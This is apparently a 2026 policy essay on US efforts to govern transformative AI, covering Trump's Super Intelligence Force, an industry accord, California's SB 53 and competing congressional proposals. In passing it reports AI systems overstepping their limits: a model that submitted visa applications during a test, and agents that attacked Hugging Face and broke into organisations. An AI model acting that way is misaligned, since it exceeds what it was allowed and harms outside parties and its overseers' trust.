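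The United States had already used the name in diplomacy. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, it announced on September 25 that the two countries would open a channel for reporting AI incidents and begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement, The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments could exchange warnings without agreeing on a name, but any limit on what either builds would need a definition both accept.

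### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Force on social media on October 4. He wrote that its purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", which he said many people considered bigger than the Industrial Revolution. By that description, the Force's subject is transformative AI. Trump also promised that it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

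Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. A lawyer, he led the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, in Trump's first term. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and the defence and treasury secretaries are members. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are outside advisers. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

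Riley quotes the charter, under which the Force must prepare responses to AI-enabled threats "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture that would stifle innovation and competition". Regulatory capture means that the companies a regulator oversees come to control it. According to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, the Force is also to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. The charter's two aims can conflict, since such a law would help against threats but would also be a regulation. The reported parts of the charter don't rank the two aims, so in practice the president will decide which comes first.

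The Force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities and on what federal agencies should do under their existing powers. The report is due on February 1, 2027, if the period is counted from the announcement. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the period began when the members adopted their charter on October 15, which would make the deadline February 12.

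### The first two months

Before they had formally met, the Force's leaders publicly warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They were responding to an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. Stan, citing Bloomberg, writes that at the October 15 meeting they discussed no new laws or rules but ordered a study of AI's risks from the president's science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and control of AI models.

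CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Sacks will lead the study and that the Force set up three committees. Michael's committee will design a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches and hacks. Kupor's covers critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's covers law enforcement and responsibility. The Force left employment to the Department of Labor, although most people would first notice a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution in employment.

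The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force, led by Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The law firm Bracewell writes in *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) that the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases, advise on legislation and act as the department's contact with Clayton's group. Prosecutors may have to notify it before they open an AI case or bring charges, which the firm expects to slow them down.

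The department's new task force also absorbed the unit that challenges state AI laws, so the same office will decide which AI crimes to pursue and which states to sue over their own efforts to prevent AI harms. An administration that wants a single national policy will see this arrangement as simpler, but it means the Force's main partner in law enforcement could also face states like California in court.

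On December 3, officials from the Force met the six companies and set the Accord's first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists those dates.

| Date | What the companies accepted |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
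| January 31, 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

The companies agreed to the auditor and the standards but will only aim for the board meeting. A company can also meet the December 31 deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet examined anything. There are no penalties for missing a date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Still, the dates improve on the September text, which had none. They also fall just before the Force's report, so when its members advise Trump on whether voluntary promises are enough, they will know whether the companies kept these.

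### Whether being first makes AI safer

Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and in a CNBC interview he rejected a coordinated slowdown. There is a serious argument for his position. The country whose companies lead will probably see a dangerous ability first, and can repair its software or stock its hospitals before a rival has the same ability. The US government can also put pressure on the leading companies while they are American, which it could not do if they were Chinese. If American companies slowed down alone, the country might lose both advantages without making the world any safer.

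The argument is more convincing about foreign attackers than about accidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the models that broke into three organisations came from American developers that were among the leaders at the time. A lead protects against such failures only if the leader uses some of it for testing, as Amodei argued. Clayton could answer that the Accord's controls are meant to do this without a slowdown. Whether they do depends on the quality of the audits.

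Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or only publicity, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Without an act of Congress, the Force has no budget of its own and must borrow staff from its members' departments. UA.News, citing Politico, reports that several influential Republican senators learned of the Force only when it became public.

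The complaint about powers is only partly fair. The Force cannot fine anyone, but its members' agencies can. Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission, which Ferguson heads, or the Justice Department would act on any wrongdoing. These agencies enforce general laws, including those on fraud, unfair business practices and computer crime. They could punish a company for lying about its safety tests, but no federal law requires it to run them.

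Self-regulation is one of the disputed points. Clayton may let the AI industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He knows a similar body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, well from his time at the SEC, which supervises it. The Authority is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can expel those who break the rules. It has this power because federal law requires almost every broker who deals with the public to join, so an expelled firm has to close or find another business. An AI company, by contrast, could leave the Accord and go on selling its models. An AI body with the same power would need a similar law, and the Force would have to recommend one despite its instruction to prevent overregulation.

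### The two bodies compared

| | California's working group | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Academics | Senior officials, with two outside advisers |
| Openness | Published a draft, took comments, then published a final version | Journalists obtained the charter; the White House issues summaries of meetings |
| Time allowed | Almost nine months | 120 days |
| Link to law | Legislators were already working on a bill | May recommend laws; its members enforce existing ones |

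The academics could work openly because they had no power and dealt mainly with published research. The Force handles intelligence and reports of ongoing security breaches, so some of its work has to be secret, but that does not explain why the public had to learn its charter's contents from newspapers. Trump's promise to consult consumers and religious groups would also mean more if they had a draft to comment on, as Californians did.

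The Force has the advantage that its members can carry out much of their own advice. Michael, for example, is the Pentagon's technology chief, so he does not have to convince someone else in that job that a warning system is a good idea. But the Force is less independent than California's working group. The academics in California could publish something that embarrassed Newsom, while Clayton's members serve at the pleasure of the president who will receive their report.

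Under SB 53, California's emergency office may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of reports to the state. If Michael's warning system became such a standard and were binding, companies could report only to the federal government, and the administration would have achieved part of its single national policy without a lawsuit. A voluntary system might not qualify.

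### Goals, acceptance and staying power

SB 53 contains duties that a court can check, such as the 15-day limit, but nobody has set a target for how safe frontier AI should become. The Force's main goal of leading the world is as vague as the American AI commission's goal of staying ahead of China. The Accord sets specific dates, but only for hiring and meetings.

California's legislature, its governor and at least one leading developer accepted SB 53, but the Trump administration opposes separate state rules. Six companies accepted the Accord, but Congress has had no part in it. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Lau and colleagues report that some of them would prefer their own select committee on AI.

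It is too early to say whether either goal will survive a change of government. Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor could not repeal SB 53 without the legislature, but a new attorney general could neglect to enforce it. The Force may end before Trump leaves office, since it was established for 120 days, according to the White House's account of its first meeting. Unless he extends it, nobody will be in charge of checking the Accord after February.

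A law backs California's goal, but the fines are small and there is no money for the computing cluster. The Accord has no statute or budget behind it. The companies have a commercial reason to honour it, since several sell to the government and all would like to avoid a stricter law, but that reason will weaken if Congress starts writing one anyway.

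## Whether a national body could guide transformative AI

The Super Intelligence Force answers to the president and has 120 days to report. Others want a national body with more independence or power, such as a commission or a committee of Congress, but they disagree about its goals. Two progressive legislators want a federal department that could ban some AI systems, while a body that advises Congress on China wanted the government to build AGI as fast as possible.

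### The four proposals

Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, asks Congress for a bipartisan commission that would make its first report within six months. Zoë Baird advised the commerce secretary on technology under Joe Biden. She wants the members to include leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts. They would answer four questions:

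1. What is the federal government's role, and what abilities does it urgently need to build?
2. What are the developers and users of AI systems responsible for, and how should the government enforce it?
3. How should developers, agencies and allied governments share information about risks?
4. Which international agreements are most urgent, including any with China?

These questions are mostly about means. Baird takes as given the goal of making AI safe while keeping America's lead. She also wants Congress to require embedded independent reviewers and government safety reviews now, without waiting for the commission.

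Baird's precedents are weaker than they look. One is the commission that reviewed the intelligence agencies after the Cold War. In Tama's study, participants and officials rated its influence at only 2.78 out of five. Another is a task force that the Markle Foundation, which she then led, set up in April 2002. Within six months it produced a blueprint for sharing intelligence, but it was a private group, and the 9/11 Commission took another 20 months to adopt its ideas, which Congress then made law.

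The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank where Baird is a senior fellow, argues in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* that Congress should act on the danger of automated AI research, in which AI systems design better ones. A joint select committee is a temporary committee with members from both chambers. Its members will vote on any bills that come out of its work, so it needs a champion in Congress less than a commission does. The two chambers can also create one by a resolution that doesn't need the president's signature, whereas a commission usually requires a law, which does.

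On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans to the department before building a model and get its approval before releasing one. Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* mentions penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

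The ban could cover much more than its name suggests. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion is close to the usual definition of AGI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people. Chatbots can already do that, so the department would have to decide how much deception counts.

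The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on trade and security, made the opposite recommendation in November 2024. It asked Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI and data centre companies and give the work the highest priority for supplies. If AGI brings a decisive military advantage, there is a case for such a programme, because private companies may not protect their laboratories well enough against spies or put the country's needs first.

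Critics objected that the commission had shown little evidence of a comparable Chinese programme, and China's latest five-year plan still mentions general AI in only one phrase and gives it no budget. The analogy with a bomb is also poor because there is no agreed test for AGI, whereas it is clear whether a bomb has exploded. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, adds that rivals would notice such a project and might sabotage it before it succeeded. Schmidt had chaired the American commission on AI, so his objection is unlikely to come from indifference to competition with China.

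### What the next Congress can do

In the Congress that convenes on January 3, 2027, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of the 435 in the House, according to The Arab American News' *Michigan Dems back Van Hollen as Schumer retains Senate leadership* (2026). The Senate needs 60 votes to end debate on most bills, so Democrats would need four Republicans. To override a veto by President Trump, who has opposed most regulation of AI, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

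A select committee avoids the veto but competes with existing committees for authority over AI. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* quotes Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, saying that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, a Democrat who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first, and Sanders, who also expects to chair a committee, did not endorse the idea. Chris Van Hollen, who had promised to pursue basic safety legislation within 100 days, supported a joint committee but lost the Democratic leadership vote to Chuck Schumer.

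In 2023 Schumer held nine closed meetings on AI with company executives and others, which led to the Senate working group's report and its $32 billion research target. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that the secrecy contributed to the failure of bills on deceptive AI and privacy, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals. They may be partly right, but Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, and open hearings might not have kept them there.

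### Choosing goals before the effects are known

All four proposals assume that people know enough about AI to choose a goal now. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a technology is easy to change early in its life, but nobody can then foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission on motor cars in the 1900s, which worried most about the dust that cars raised from untarred roads.

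Forecasts have not removed this dilemma for AI, since estimates of when AGI will arrive differ by more than twenty years and experts have often underestimated progress. But some of AI's effects become visible sooner than others. AI agents have already broken into outside companies, so legislators know a fair amount about that danger. They know much less about how many jobs AI will replace, so a commission that set an employment goal today might repeat the mistake about the dust.

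Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out to be wrong. Congress could repeal a testing rule in a year. It could also repeal a ban on superintelligence, but the release of a system that people can't control may be impossible to reverse. This is the best argument for the ban. Its opponents would answer that losing the lead to China might be just as irreversible, and that a long pause could cause deaths by delaying medical advances. Collingridge's rule can't settle the dispute until the two sides agree on which of these losses is likely.

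A national body can help with smaller measures. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for steps that would cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never became dangerous. They are not sure that slowing AI development would do more good than harm, so instead of deciding now, they want the government to define thresholds at which automated research would probably pose severe risks. If AI passed a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move people and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the use of existing AI.

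Such thresholds depend on continued measurement. A bipartisan House bill would have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models, track how well AI systems do AI research. The center could ask developers for their own figures, including estimates of work completed without human review, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. But companies would take part voluntarily, one of the sponsors said in a statement reported in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. A company close to a threshold would have the most to lose from supplying accurate figures.

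### Bringing rivals to one goal

Trump wants the United States to win the AI race, Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants companies to slow down, so no wording of a national goal can satisfy all three on the main question. House Democrats set up their own commission on AI for 2026 (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2025), but a one-party body can at most unite that party, and Democrats are split between a ban and narrower rules.

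Two earlier American bodies show when a bipartisan group can settle a dispute of this kind. Ronald Reagan created a commission on Social Security, the public pension system, in December 1981. The pension fund was due to run short by mid-1983, and both parties knew that late cheques would anger millions of voters. The commission reported in January 1983, after its leading members had bargained privately with the White House, and Congress passed a law that spring. In 2011 Congress created a joint select committee on the deficit, with an equal number of members from each party. It gave the committee less than four months to agree on a plan and guaranteed a vote on that plan. Failure would trigger automatic spending cuts of about $1.2 trillion. The committee still failed, because Republicans would not accept enough tax increases and Democrats would not accept enough benefit cuts without those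 tax increases.

The Social Security commission and the deficit committee both had deadlines, but only the commission had one that voters would notice on the day it passed. The parties also agreed that pensions should be paid and disagreed about who should bear the cost. Transformative AI has no such deadline, and people disagree about whether to build it at all. A six-month commission on AI would therefore be more like the deficit committee, unless it sought agreement on something more modest than a common goal.

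The smaller request would be a set of minimum safeguards, which people could accept for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of consensus an "incompletely theorized agreement". The table applies the idea to three measures now before Congress.

| Safeguard | Reason to support it if you want to lead | Reason if you want to slow down | Reason if you want a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
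| Mandatory incident reports | The government learns of foreign attacks and flaws | Evidence shows when to slow | The public sees the danger |
| Independent testing | Customers and allies trust American models | Testing takes time and finds faults | Tests can find banned abilities |
| Ability to shut a model down | A stolen or faulty model does less harm | Companies can stop when a test goes badly | A ban is impossible to enforce without it |

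There are signs that legislators could agree on something like this. Cruz dismissed the new committee but hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk, and has said he wants to make progress with a testing bill from the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Common Dreams' 'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* reports that ten House members, including three Republicans, asked their leaders in September to move quickly on oversight, security and transparency. In an AP-NORC poll that month, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

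The safeguards also partly answer Philip Sporn's old objection to official national goals, because a rule against a particular danger leaves people free to pursue different ends. However, the safeguards do not settle what happens after a bad test result. Someone who wants to lead would fix the model and continue, while someone who wants a ban would stop. Legislators would find it easier to argue about a specific fault in a specific model than about superintelligence in general, but they would still need to decide who has the final word.

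AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that in early December lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones. Companies and the White House want a single national standard, while many Democrats want to keep laws such as California's. The most likely compromise is a federal minimum standard in exchange for some limit on state laws, and a commission could work out how far that limit should go without first deciding how the AI race should end.

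### Companies and foreign competitors

A commission cannot bind a company, and a shared objective can do so only if Congress turns it into law. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued on CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write rules for AI than the people building it. This is true of individual legislators, who were also less qualified than manufacturers to write rules for aircraft and medicines. In those cases, Congress created agencies with technical staff and the power to issue orders that companies must obey. Several Democrats now want a similar agency for AI, and others back a permanent AI safety board in the Commerce Department.

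The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a drug does little harm to outsiders before regulators approve it for sale, while an AI model can do harm during testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a test. An agency that examined models only before public release would have acted too late, so a useful law has to cover what companies do in their own laboratories. The Sanders and Casar bill does this by requiring plans before development. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026), Van Hollen wanted to make companies liable for risks from internal development, including models they never intend to release.

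Foreign competition is the harder problem. Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. A simple model shows that whether they are right depends on what each government thinks would happen to the winner of a race. Suppose the United States and China can each pause or continue. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for the United States.

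| Outcome | If the leader can control what it builds | If the leader may lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 |
| Only the United States continues | 4 | 2 |
| Both continue | 1 | 1 |
| Only the United States pauses | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, the United States does better by continuing than by pausing, whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if China continues. China reasons the same way, so both continue and get 1, when both would have gotten 3 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second column, only one number has changed, but the United States would now rather pause if it expects China to pause. Each government then mainly needs assurance that the other will keep its word.

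Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", which puts him in the first column, and Sanders is in the second. This gives some support to the view that national goals feed a race. A government that announces it must be first signals to its rival that it holds the first-column view and will not pause. The Manhattan Project proposal would have sent that signal more strongly than any speech. A goal of avoiding loss of control would send a better signal, though a rival might suspect it was a trick to gain time.

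People who want to lead reasonably answer that China will not slow down just because Americans publish a gentler goal, and that a country with a large lead has time to negotiate. Negotiation works only if both sides can check that an agreement is being kept. Satellites can spot large AI data centres, but an inspector would also have to know whether the chips inside were training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. Fist and colleagues therefore recommend developing ways to verify agreements between governments that distrust each other. That research is useful to people in both columns and would be a sensible subject for Baird's fourth question.

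### How fast a body would have to work

The American commission on AI needed about 30 months from its founding law in August 2018 to its final report in March 2021. To see what a delay like that would mean now, suppose that the length of task AI can do, which METR calls its time horizon, doubles every four months. Over a number of months *m* it grows by a factor of

2^(*m*/4)

If the length of the tasks a model can do doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 180 (2^7.5) in 30 months, about 2.8 (2^1.5) in Baird's six months, and about 2 in the Force's 120 days. A model that could do two-hour tasks when the body began would do four-hour tasks after 120 days and nearly six-hour tasks after six months. After 30 months it would do tasks that take a person nine weeks of full-time work.

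The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Fist and colleagues use seven months for software and five for cybersecurity.

| Time to report | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 2.0-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Six months | 2.8-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 30 months | About 180-fold | 64-fold | About 20-fold |

At every rate in the table, AI would change greatly before a 30-month commission finished. Over six months, the task horizon would grow two- or threefold, which a commission's members could keep up with. But these figures assume a trend that may not continue, and the horizon mostly measures well-defined software tasks. AI that can do tasks 180 times as long does not have 180 times the effect on the economy. A commission's advice may also stay relevant longer than its facts, as the AI commission's call for trained staff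 did.

Six months is also optimistic. The AI commission started work seven months after the law that created it, partly because legislators and departments had to choose its members. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would more than triple during a seven-month delay. Congress could shorten the wait by naming the members in the law and lending them staff who already evaluate AI models.

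Interim reports like the AI commission's quarterly memos help with the rest. If Baird's commission sent quarterly memos after its first report, legislators would never be working from advice more than a few months old, and the horizon would grow by about 70% between memos. But members who have to agree every quarter will tend to choose the recommendations that are easiest to agree on.

Others would prefer a standing body. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) describes a letter in which Senator Ben Ray Luján argues that task forces have taught legislators about AI but can't replace an institution that builds expertise and keeps watch. Congress had a similar body for nuclear energy from 1946 to 1977, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had members from both chambers and its own expert staff, and wrote the laws on the subject. It could act quickly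 because it had few rivals, but critics complained that it had come to promote the industry it was supposed to oversee, and Congress abolished it. A permanent AI committee would face the same risk of promoting its industry, particularly if it relied on a few companies for information.

Triggers are faster still, but a later Congress can override them. The automatic cuts that followed the deficit committee's failure took effect in 2013, and Congress then raised the spending limits several times. Legislators would face similar pressure if a trigger were about to halt a profitable AI model. A trigger that required only a public report and an extra round of tests would probably survive longer than one that stopped development.

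### If AI spreads slowly

Some people think this haste is unnecessary. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods, which can be fast, from the development of useful products and from their adoption, which depends on how quickly people and organisations change. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. If AI spreads in the same way, ordinary legislatures, courts and regulators will have time to respond, and drastic measures based on guesses about superintelligence could do more harm than the technology. In September, Johnson similarly said that Congress should not panic and should treat AI as it had treated earlier technologies, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

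The argument is strongest on employment, where the mistaken forecast about radiologists supports it. A commission on jobs and income could reasonably take two years, and it would have more evidence at the end than at the start.

The argument is weaker on accidents and attacks, because these can happen before customers adopt anything. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only an internet connection. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was a failure of ordinary computer security, and that stronger defences would have stopped it. They may be right about that case. But better defences also need funding and a deadline, and the people who run hospitals and power grids cannot set that deadline sensibly without knowing what the newest models can do.
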